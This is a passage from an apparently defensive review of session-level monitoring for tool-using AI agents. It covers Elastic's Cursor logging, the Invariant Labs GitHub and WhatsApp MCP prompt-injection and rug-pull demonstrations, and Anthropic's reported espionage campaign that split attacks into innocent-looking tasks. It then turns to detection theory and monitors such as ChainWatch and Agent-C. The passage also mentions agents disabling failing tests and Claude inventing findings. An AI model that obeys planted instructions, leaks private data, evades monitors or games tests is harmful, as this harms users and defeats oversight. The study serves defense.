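The software company Elastic built a log in the host application to record how its own developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the design. Cursor offers hooks, which means that it runs a program of the company's choice at set moments, such as before a shell command, after an MCP call or when a subagent starts. Elastic's program approves every action and writes one line about it, with these fields:

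- `timestamp`, `user`, `email` and `host`, where `host` is the name of the computer
- `agent`, `ide`, `model` and `session_id`, where `ide` shows whether the agent ran in the editor, on the command line or remotely
- `hook_event_name`, `tool_name`, `command`, `file_path` and `mcp_server`
- `final_status`, `duration` and `duration_ms`
- `event`, which classifies the action in Elastic's standard categories
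- `raw`, the original message from Cursor

Because the `session_id` comes from the host, it can group shell commands, file reads and calls to any number of MCP servers. In the two months after the rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one, so a log of commands alone would have missed most of the activity. The developers used more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users, so reconstructing the same sessions from the servers' own logs would have been laborious.

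The log still omits the user's prompt and the model's reasoning, so an investigator can see that an agent ran a command but not whether anyone asked for it. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks. If the logging program crashes, Cursor continues by default without recording the event. Elastic chose this behavior to avoid disrupting its developers. If a machine stays active but its events stop, Elastic treats that as a warning sign.

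### Privacy and legal duties

A full record of the wifi session contains the guest password twice, in the result of the file read and in the arguments of the email. Anyone who can read the log then has the password and any other data the company's agents handled that day. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that an attacker who can alter logs can make a compromised agent's traces look harmless.

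Elastic describes its log as metadata and says it omits file contents, prompts and model responses. But the commands and file paths it records are arguments, and a command can easily contain a password or a customer's name. The `raw` field also keeps whatever Cursor sends, including any fields Cursor adds later, so Elastic's assurance depends partly on what Cursor puts in its messages.

Elastic's other precautions are stronger. It gives only a small team full access to the hook data and deletes local copies after 30 days. It also told staff before the rollout what it would collect, and says no one objected to the principle.

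Nwodo and Garg recommend redacting sensitive arguments (blanking them out) or tokenizing them (replacing them with stand-ins). If the same password always gets the same stand-in, a monitor can still match a password in an email to the same password in a file, which it can't do after redaction. Keeping no content is the most private option, but it can make detectors less accurate, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

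Trace fields can also expose customer data. If a host puts a customer number in `baggage` and sends it with every call, every outside company that runs one of the servers receives the number.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which Guda and colleagues quote, will require high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and help to identify risks. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

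## Documented attacks that span several calls

Keeping session records takes work and creates privacy problems, so operators need evidence that some attacks can't be detected from single calls. Researchers provided much of that evidence in two staged demonstrations in 2025. That November, Anthropic reported a real espionage campaign made up of small, ordinary-looking tasks.

### A public bug report that exposed private files

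GitHub stores software projects in repositories. An owner can keep a repository private, but anyone may file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers at the security company Invariant Labs set up a public repository with a Pac-Man game and several private ones. They planted an instruction in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked an agent to look at the game's open issues. The agent was Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop application, connected to GitHub's official MCP server. It read the issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put that material in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

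| Call | On its own | With the request and the earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| List the game's open issues | An owner checking a project | Matches the request |
| Read an issue | Text from a stranger, which may contain an instruction | Matches the request |
| Read private repositories | An owner opening their own files | The user asked only about the game, and the agent has just read a stranger's text |
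| Open a pull request on the game | An owner changing their own project | The new text comes from private repositories |

Every tool worked as its developer intended, and every call used the owner's permissions. A per-call check was most likely to catch the attack at the second or fourth call. A filter might have flagged the instruction in the issue, although Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors miss this attack (it names none and gives no counts). A filter on outgoing text might have flagged a salary, but not the name of a secret project. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing calls.

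Invariant Labs found the problem by running its own automated scanner on the GitHub server, and it reports no real victims. It proposes a simple session-level monitor that lets an agent access only one repository per session. The rule compares the repository named in each call's arguments with those in earlier calls, so it would have stopped the demonstration at the third call. It would also stop an agent from copying a bug fix between two of its owner's projects, and Invariant Labs doesn't report how often the rule would block ordinary work. The company sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a financial interest in showing that they are needed, though it published the full record of the demonstration.

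Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem through changes to its server alone. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode that, on public repositories, hides issues and comments from the agent if their authors don't have permission to change the code. This would have kept the planted issue away from the agent. But it also stops the agent from reading bug reports from strangers, which are much of the reason to have a public issue tracker. GitHub's server now also strips hidden text from issues by default.

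### A tool that changed after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published seven weeks before the GitHub work, also describes a demonstration by researchers. They connected the code editor Cursor to a trustworthy MCP server for WhatsApp and to a second server that they controlled, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved this tool, the second server added instructions about WhatsApp to the tool's definition, combining a rug pull with tool poisoning. When the agent next sent a message, it sent the user's chat history to the researchers' number.

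Seen from outside, the attack consists of two calls to the trustworthy server, first one that lists chats and then one that sends a message. An automated per-call check had a better chance of catching this attack than the GitHub one, because the last call alone contained an unfamiliar number and a message full of other conversations. The user had less information than such a check, since Cursor's confirmation dialog showed only a bare phone number and the beginning of the message.

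Narayan and colleagues, whose six-stage model of attacks draws on both demonstrations, describe this one differently, with a compromised WhatsApp server and an agent that calls the fact tool twice. Their monitor would detect the changed tool definition at the second call. In the original attack, the WhatsApp server was not compromised and the agent did not need to call the fact tool, so the monitor might have had no such call to examine. Comparing tool definitions whenever a server supplies them would have produced evidence of the change before any call.

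Two days later the researchers added an experiment without a hostile server, in which a WhatsApp message with a planted instruction made the agent leak the user's contacts. They found this version slightly harder to get working, and one of their guesses about why is that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions.

In each of these experiments, an attack succeeded on one setup. Li, He and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of tests in *STAC*. They found that chains of individually harmless-looking calls led to a harmful result 91% of the time on average across eight agents, including one running OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1.

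### An espionage campaign divided into small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

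The attackers built a program that directed many instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected them through MCP servers to common open-source security tools. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as approving the move from scanning a network to breaking into it.

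The attackers' program broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate agents. The attackers also told Claude they worked for a security firm that was testing defenses. Real security firms do this work with the same tools, so a per-call check of one network scan would have found little evidence of an attack.

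In the GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations, one session's record contains nearly the whole attack. In this case, the attackers' program combined results from many sessions, and any one of them might have looked to a monitor like a competent security test. A monitor would have to link sessions, probably by account, to detect that one customer was probing banks and government agencies in several countries at once.

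Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the targets. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pattern visible in metadata alone. Anthropic's shorter post of the same title (2025) first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day. Anthropic hasn't described the detector or said how many requests went through before it raised an alert. The case is therefore good evidence that accumulated activity can expose an attack, but it gives little indication of how early.

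Several outsiders doubted parts of Anthropic's account. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same intruder. He adds that existing tools already detect the off-the-shelf techniques the attackers used. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, points out that outsiders still don't know which tasks AI sped up or how often people had to step in. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, finds it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice them.

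Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately. He also acknowledged that people had built the attackers' program, and that building it was the hardest part. According to Anthropic's report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work, which further qualifies the claim of autonomy.

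Most of these doubts concern the AI's autonomy and the attackers' identity, not whether the attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. However, the public evidence for that division also comes only from Anthropic.

### Reports from 2026

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compare the espionage group with other attackers. They selected 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to classify, then matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. The espionage group used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk and fewer than several it rated as low risk.

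A monitor that counted kinds of suspicious action would therefore not have singled the group out. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for how it chained techniques together with an AI agent. This supports looking at sequences, but the argument is somewhat circular, because they gave the group the maximum risk score of 100 and that score includes the attack's impact, which they already knew. As of June 2026, Anthropic was still developing detection signals for multistep execution and for operations through MCP servers.

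Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from a Russian espionage group with more than 20 targets to individuals working alone.

One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organizations. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel, and saved files carried target lists and stolen credentials from one session to the next. As in the 2025 campaign, a single subagent's record would contain only a fragment of the attack.

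A Russian-speaking attacker used prompt injection to make an AI vendor's automated testing environment expose its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. This is the closest real counterpart to the GitHub demonstration, in which text from an outsider also led an automated system to expose secrets.

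Several attackers also used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer to a model provider. The provider logs the attacker's calls under the key owner's account, so a monitor that groups calls by customer mixes them with the owner's ordinary work.

Anthropic describes these operations at length but gives little detail on how it noticed them. It also cautions that they are the most notable cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

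### The Promptware Kill Chain review

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, review 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a form of malware, which they call promptware, with up to seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's instruction reaches the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the model disregards its safety training or the application's rules.
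3. Reconnaissance: the instruction makes the model look for useful data and tools.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives for later use, in the model's saved memory or in stored documents.
5. Command and control: the attacker can keep sending new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Action on objective: the attacker achieves the goal, such as stealing data.

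For each case, Brodt and colleagues recorded which stages occurred. They describe the cases as "prominent" and "popular" but give no criteria for choosing them. Many are demonstrations by researchers. The sample omits both Invariant Labs demonstrations and the 2025 espionage campaign, so it is incomplete even for well-known cases.

According to the paper's abstract, at least 21 of the 36 attacks passed through four or more stages, and this is the figure usually quoted. The introduction gives at least 15, and counting the rows in the paper's table gives 22. The introduction's figure may cover only 2025 and January 2026, because the table lists 15 such attacks for that period. Either 21 or 22 is a majority, and no attack had more than five stages.

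A larger problem is that a stage isn't a tool call. In 33 of the 36 cases, the coding includes initial access, privilege escalation and an action on objective, so one more stage brings the count to four. A malicious email that sits in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it counts as persistence, and five of the 13 four-stage attacks reach four through stored content of this kind. An assistant could complete such an attack with one search and one reply, which gives a session-level monitor almost no sequence to analyze. Narayan and colleagues cite the figure of 21 to argue for monitoring whole sessions, but it supports that argument only weakly.

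Brodt and colleagues also find that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. But three cases are a small baseline, and researchers have more reason to publish an elaborate new attack than a simple one. In one attack that caused a real loss, someone needed only three stages to talk an AI agent into releasing $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

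### How far case reports go

In these cases, spies and criminals as well as researchers carried out attacks that span several calls. Designers of monitors can look for the patterns seen in them, such as an agent that reads private data and then writes somewhere public, or a customer who runs many small jobs against unrelated targets.

The documented cases don't show how common attacks that span several calls are. Invariant Labs published attacks that worked, Anthropic chose the most notable cases from the use of its own models, and Brodt and colleagues collected attacks that were already public. None of them counted the ordinary sessions over the same period. The attack rate is therefore unknown, and so is a monitor's precision in real use, which depends on that rate.

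It is also unknown whether a monitor would have caught these attacks. Narayan and colleagues trace the GitHub case through their design and conclude that the design would raise a critical alert at the fourth call. But it isn't a working system, and they themselves assigned the values it would react to, knowing that the session was an attack. A developer publishing part of a private project could produce much the same calls, since the agent would read a private repository and then open a pull request on a public one. The case reports contain no harmless sessions like this, so they provide no way to estimate how often a monitor that stops the attacks would also stop harmless ones.

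## Theories of detecting plans from sequences of actions

Theory offers some help in deciding which sequences of calls should worry an operator, since case reports alone can't settle the question. Much of this theory predates AI agents. Security researchers in the 1990s recorded a program's normal behavior and flagged anything unfamiliar. Researchers in goal recognition tried to infer which of several goals best explains the actions seen so far. Recent proposals for monitoring agents add stages of attack and rules about the order of calls.

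### Unfamiliar runs of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for break-ins by recording the system calls of programs that have full control of a machine. Two runs of such a program rarely make the same calls from start to finish, but the order of calls over short stretches was very consistent, so the researchers used these short sequences to define the program's normal behavior.

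Their method slides a window along the record of a normal run and stores which calls follow which, and at what distance. In one example, the window covers a call and the three after it, and the normal run is:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

The stored patterns include `read` one place after `open` and `mmap` two places after it. If a later run has `open` instead of the second `mmap`, four pairs of calls don't match any stored pattern. One of them is an `open` directly after another `open`. A run of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

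For the mail program sendmail, the researchers built the set of normal patterns from 112 test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the set contained only about 1,500 pairs. They then ran known attacks and compared the resulting system calls with this set. An attack through a special command-line option gave 4.1% mismatches, four runs of an attack through the logging system gave between 1.5% and 4.2%, and an attack that abused an old mail alias gave 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, gave 1.8%, so no single threshold would catch all these attacks and ignore the fault.

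The test messages were artificial. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also recorded normal behavior from programs in everyday use.

The method assumes that a program's short sequences of system calls are consistent and that an attack produces some unusual ones. Forrest and colleagues thought the first assumption likely to hold for many programs because their system calls sit at fixed places in fixed code. An AI agent's model instead generates each tool call afresh, and the user may ask for something new every day. An agent with one narrow job, such as matching invoices to orders, might still behave consistently enough for the method to work.

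The second assumption is harder to defend for agents. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's account, because the programs would then behave normally. Prompt injection is similar because the agent uses its ordinary tools with the user's permissions. An office agent often reads a file and then sends an email, so that pair of calls looks normal even if the email contains a password. The 1996 method also ignores the calls' arguments, so it has the same limits as a monitor that uses only metadata.

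### Ranking goals by how well they explain the actions

Goal recognition starts from a list of things an agent might be trying to do. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, rank the goals on the list with Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) P(G)

- G is one goal from the list, and O is the sequence of observed actions.
- P(G), the prior, is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen an action.
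- P(O | G), the likelihood, is the probability of these actions if the agent is pursuing G.
- P(G | O), the posterior, is the probability of the goal given the actions.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum over all the goals makes the posteriors add up to 1.

The likelihood is the hard part, because nobody has a table of how often each goal leads to each sequence. Ramírez and Geffner get it from planning software. For each goal, the software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

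P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Actions on the cheapest route to a goal make Δ negative and push the likelihood towards 1. Actions that would be a detour push it towards 0.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and its first move is up. It has three possible goals, all further up the grid: M is directly above the agent, L is to the left and R is to the right. Starting sideways would add two moves to the shortest route to M, so Δ is −2 for M. The shortest routes to L and R can start either up or sideways, so Δ is 0 for both. With β set to 1 and equal priors, the posterior is about 47% for M and 27% each for L and R. M is therefore the most likely single goal, although there is about a 53% chance that the agent is heading for L or R.

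One sequence here fits several goals because their plans share a first step. More observations usually help, but it can take many of them. In another example, an agent takes an indirect route to one of six possible goals. Three wrong goals rank highest until step 3. After step 7, two wrong goals rank highest, one of which was not among the earlier three. The true goal ranks first only after step 11.

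Even a complete record of tool calls may not show which of two goals an agent is pursuing. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent whose job is to make a failing test suite pass. It runs a command that comments out one line of a test, then runs the tests. The agent may be investigating the failure or disabling a check it can't satisfy, and the command is the same in both cases.

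The priors matter as much as the likelihoods. If one session in a thousand involves data theft, and a sequence of calls is ten times as likely in a theft as in ordinary work, the posterior probability of theft given that sequence is still only about 1%. A low attack rate lowers a detector's precision for the same reason.

Ramírez and Geffner included a computer intrusion problem in their tests, with 180 possible actions across 20 machines and an average of 15 possible goals. Given only a tenth of the hacker's actions, their program always ranked the true goal first, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for that rank. With half or more of the actions, there were no ties. However, every possible goal was an attack, and the simulated hacker always followed an optimal plan. The test shows that the method can tell one attack from another, but not whether it can tell hackers from ordinary users,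 because it included no ordinary users.

The model also assumes that every action has a predictable effect, that the observer and the agent both know the starting situation, and that the agent keeps one goal throughout. All three assumptions fail when an agent opens a shared file that contains a planted instruction. Neither the agent nor the observer knows what the file contains, so they cannot predict what opening it will return, and the instruction changes the agent's goal.

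### ChainWatch: six stages and a hidden Markov model

In July 2026, Narayan and colleagues proposed ChainWatch, a session-level monitor that would sit between an MCP client and its servers and label each call with a stage of attack. They call it a "design specification" and haven't built it, estimated the probabilities it depends on, or tested it on data. Still, it is an unusually explicit attempt to turn a theory of attack into a monitor for MCP.

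| Stage | Signs in the calls |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Requests for the list of tools, few arguments, quick sampling of different tools |
| 2. Trust building | Ordinary calls with little sensitive data, all to one server |
| 3. Injection | Instructions or XML tags in results, or results that don't fit the tool's description |
| 4. Escalation | A move from reading to writing, more sensitive arguments, data passed from call to call |
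| 5. Lateral movement | Calls across servers, changes to MCP configuration files, new agents started |
| 6. Exfiltration | A read followed by a network call, or a communication tool carrying data |

Many of these signs also appear in harmless sessions. Clients routinely request a list of a server's tools, and any agent that edits a document moves from reading to writing.

ChainWatch would convert each call into 20 numbers, in five groups:

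| Group | Features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool category | 5 | Whether the call reads, writes, executes, uses the network or changes a configuration |
| Parameter sensitivity | 1 | A score for credentials, file paths, web addresses and encoded data in the arguments |
| Data flow | 4 | Internal reads, external writes, data taken from an earlier result, and calls that cross servers |
| Timing | 3 | The gap since the last call, the recent rate of calls, and the age of the session |
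| Output | 7 | Commands in the text, XML tags, a mismatch with the description, unusual volume, a changed tool definition, encoded data, and external web addresses |

ChainWatch's timing and tool category features need only metadata, but most of its other features need the tool calls' arguments or results. An operator who keeps neither couldn't run ChainWatch as designed.

A hidden Markov model then turns the numbers into stages. It is a standard statistical model for a process whose true condition nobody can observe directly. It has three main parts:

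- The hidden states are the conditions themselves, which in ChainWatch are the six stages.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to each other state at the next call.
- The emission probabilities give the chance of seeing a particular set of features in each state.

A further set of probabilities covers the state at the first call. Given a session's features, the model finds the stages that best account for them. For a sequence of stages s₁, s₂, … and feature sets v₁, v₂, …, the joint probability is

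P(s, v) = P(s₁) P(v₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) P(v₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂) P(v₃ | s₃) × …

Each stage therefore depends directly only on the one before it, and each call's features only on the current stage.

In an invented example, the last call was at Stage 2, and the next call's features have a probability of 0.05 at Stage 2 and 0.5 at Stage 4. If the chance of staying at Stage 2 is 0.6 and the chance of jumping to Stage 4 is 0.1, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.03 for Stage 2 and 0.05 for Stage 4, so the model picks Stage 4. If the chance of a jump were 0.05 instead, the product for Stage 4 would be 0.025, and the model would pick Stage 2. ChainWatch has no measured values for these probabilities, so until someone estimates them, nobody can know which stage the model would assign to a borderline call.

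The six states also leave no room for a session that isn't an attack. A harmless call has to receive one of the six labels, most naturally "trust building", and the model can't answer that nothing is wrong. Telling attacks from ordinary work is left to five rules, which look at the latest ten calls:

- R1 gives a warning when access to sensitive data comes straight after reconnaissance.
- R2 gives a warning when a session uses two or more servers while sensitive data is moving.
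- R3 gives a critical alert when a "high-stage" read comes before a network call that carries the data, with at most five steps between them.
- R4 gives a warning when the stage jumps forward by two or more.
- R5 gives a critical alert when an agent changes a configuration at Stage 4 or later.

A warning goes to a person for review, while a critical alert blocks the pending call. Narayan and colleagues chose a window of ten calls because the attacks they had read about took four to seven. They write that the patterns behind the rules don't appear in harmless work, but they give no data for this. They also concede that R2 could raise false alerts in companies whose normal work spans several services.

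### The banking scenario, call by call

Narayan and colleagues trace five attacks through the design by hand. In the first, an attacker uses a banking agent to send money to their own account. These are the published stages and rules:

| Call | Kind of call | Stage | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_balance` | Read | 1 | None |
| `list_payees` | Read | 2 | None |
| `add_payee` | Write, highly sensitive | 4 | R4 (warning) |
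| `transfer_funds` | Network, using earlier data | 6 | R3 (critical) |

R4 fires correctly at the third call, because the stage jumps from 2 to 4. R3 is a problem because it requires a "high-stage" read, and the two reads come at Stages 1 and 2, while the only Stage 4 call is a write. The paper doesn't say where "high-stage" begins, but R3 could fire only if it included Stage 2, which would leave the term with little meaning.

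Taken literally, the rules give this session two warnings, because the jump from Stage 4 to Stage 6 also satisfies R4. Only a critical alert blocks a call, so the money would leave the account unless a person reacted to a warning in time. The scenario based on the WhatsApp demonstration has a similar error, since its outcome is a critical alert even though only R4 fires. R3 works as written in the GitHub scenario, where the agent reads a file at Stage 4 before it opens the pull request.

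Broadening R3 to include writes would fix the banking case, but it would probably also block legitimate payments. For example, a customer who has just moved house might make the same four calls in the same order to check their balance, look through their payees, add the new landlord and pay the first month's rent.

### Rules over time

Some policies need no estimate of anyone's goal or stage, only an order of events. Computer scientists write them in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "earlier" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, has a compact example:

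G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies", so the rule forbids access to data at any step where the agent isn't authenticated.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a system that enforces richer rules of this kind before a call runs. One of their rules is for an online shop. Before the agent looks up an order, it must have found the customer's ID from an email address, and that ID must belong to the owner of the order. Leaving out two checks for errors, the rule in logic is:

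∀t: tool(t) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t))

Whenever the agent looks up an order at step t, it must already have looked up the order's owner at an earlier step t′. The rule compares values across calls and gets the order's owner from the shop's database, so it also stops a properly logged-in customer from looking up someone else's order.

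When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the session record. It then passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. If no continuation of the session could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model try again. After a set number of failures, it records an error instead.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record obeys the rules and Agent-C lets a call through, the record still obeys them with that call added. The proof covers any model and any prompt, including an attacker's. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, and it covers only calls that go through Agent-C.

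Agent-C was also tested on simulated customer service. On 17 retail tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, an unrestricted agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29% of cases, but never did so with Agent-C. On ordinary retail tasks, the share completed within policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5%, so the restrictions didn't hinder the work. Agent-C also scored 100% for obeying the policy throughout, but this mostly confirms the proof, since the test checks the same policy that the rules encode.

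The proof applies to the rule as written, which may differ from the intended policy. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postal code. The published rule covers only email, so on its own it would block an honest customer who gave a name and postal code. Kamath and colleagues present the rule as an illustration, and the omission is easy to fix once someone notices it.

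*MENTOR* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate written requirements into temporal rules, and another model labels text such as tool results while the agent runs. This saves a lot of expert work, but the guarantee holds only if the translation and the labels are correct, and there is no proof of either.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program's execution. In Basin and colleagues' (2012) summary, the sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether such a policy holds, and a sequence that obeys the policy must also have obeyed it at every earlier step. Policies that meet both conditions are called safety properties, and the authentication rule is one of them.

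An agent with an open file has not violated the policy "close every file you open" while it may still close the file. Agent-C can express this policy, but it can detect a violation only when the model tries to end the session with the file still open.

A monitor that sees only a sequence of actions can't enforce a policy such as "Never read customer records for a dishonest purpose." An honest employee and a dishonest one can produce the same sequence, and the monitor has to give both the same verdict. Designers can only replace such a policy with one about visible actions, such as a limit on how many records an agent may open, and accept that the new policy won't match the original perfectly.

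A rule also catches only what its author thought to forbid. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) shows that if each rule covers exactly one attack pattern, n rules can catch at most the share of attacks that follow the n most common patterns. With ten equally common patterns, for example, even four carefully written rules have a recall of at most 40%.

Zhang's limit follows almost directly from the condition that each rule covers one pattern, which is the weak point of the argument. The authentication rule, for example, covers every attack that involves looking up a stranger's order, whatever comes before the lookup. The limit does not apply to broad rules like this, but they are more likely to block legitimate work.

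### From proofs to error rates

The theories show that some attacks are detectable in principle, but each theory requires different conditions. Looking for unfamiliar sequences works only if normal behavior is stable and the attack disturbs it. Goal recognition works only if the attacker's goal is on the list of candidate goals and requires different actions from the honest goals. A temporal rule works only if someone foresaw the attack and the record includes everything the rule refers to.

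*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, October 2026) shows that none of this gives a recall or a false positive rate. The study checked recorded sessions from existing test sets against temporal rules, without running any agent. Its five general rules require approval before risky actions such as deleting data or moving money.

Three established monitoring programs and the researchers' own program all flagged the same 347 of the 483 attacks from the STAC study. Because the four programs agreed, and one has a machine-checked proof that it applies rules correctly, they almost certainly applied the rules correctly here. They missed the other 136 attacks because those ended in actions that none of the five rules covered.

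On AgentDojo, a test set of prompt injection attacks on simulated agents, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on the 2024 model GPT-4o and 29.3% of the harmless sessions. AgentDojo's sessions contain no approvals because the user speaks only once, at the start. Every risky action therefore broke a rule, so the session-level monitor in effect checked each call separately.

A more specific rule did make use of the history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking sessions with the same three calls, which read the inbox, fetch past transactions and send money. In the harmless one, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked one, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a planted email. Their rule raises an alert when

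transfer(p) ∧ ¬⧫known_payee(p)

where ∧ means "and", and ⧫ means "at some earlier point". The alert therefore goes off when the agent pays someone who has never appeared as a payer or payee in the account data. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this cut the false positive rate on banking sessions from 44% to 24%, while recall on successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking sessions, so the first of those changes amounts to five fewer false alarms. The rule would also flag the tenant who pays a new landlord.

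AgentDojo's recordings could also be used for a first test of ChainWatch, although they have no timestamps and so couldn't supply the timing features. Narayan and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they write that no existing benchmark has the labelled sessions they need.

The same rules also have different error rates on different kinds of work. In AgentDojo's banking sessions, the five general rules caught 97% of successful attacks and flagged 79% of harmless sessions. In its travel sessions, they caught 17% and flagged 11%. Moving money is a large part of ordinary banking but a small part of planning a trip, and nobody could have predicted the size of that effect from a proof about the rules.

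## Experiments with detectors trained on session records

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules by hand and then measured how often the rules went wrong. A developer can instead collect sessions already known to be attacked or harmless and train software to tell them apart, so nobody has to foresee each attack. However, the software may learn differences in the data that have nothing to do with attacks.

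### How a detector learns from labelled sessions

The developer labels each session 1 for attacked or 0 for harmless. Labels are easiest to get when researchers stage the attacks, so the attacks in most training data are staged. Software then turns each session into a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as the number of files the agent read and the length of the results.

In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of detector, each feature has a weight. The detector multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

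s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for weights that make the scores fit the labels. For a session with label y, the penalty is

−y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s)

A harmless session that scores 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.22, while one that scores 0.9 adds 2.30. The software adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the total penalty over the training sessions. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a longer calculation but train in much the same way. Tree ensembles instead combine the answers of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

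The developer keeps some labelled sessions out of training and measures the detector's errors on them. The measured error rate can vary greatly depending on which sessions the developer holds back.

### Zavrak's detector and its data

Zavrak (2026) applied this approach to MCP tool calls in *MCPShield*. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) also call the detector MCPShield in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An unrelated system from February 2026, described in a different paper titled *MCPShield* (2026), probes MCP servers before an agent uses their tools. The author's name is therefore a safer label for the detector, since it avoids confusion between the two.

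The software turns each session into a graph in which every tool call is a point and a link joins each call to the next. A second kind of link joins two calls when data seems to have passed from one to the other. As a rough test for this, the software searches the later call's arguments for the first 50 characters of the earlier result, or for any of the result's first five words that has more than four characters. It skips results longer than 1,000 characters. In the wifi example, the software would add a data link between the file read and the email if guest-info.txt began "Guest wifi password: bluebird-42", but probably not if the file opened with a paragraph of welcome.

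Zavrak compared two sets of features for each call:

- The metadata set contains the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments. Identical arguments always give the same hash, but similar arguments don't give similar hashes, so the hash reveals almost nothing about their meaning.
- The content set contains one sentence embedding of the arguments and one of the result. An embedding is a list of numbers (384 here) from a language model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software embeds only the first 512 characters of each text, so the features contain no trace of an instruction planted further down a long file.

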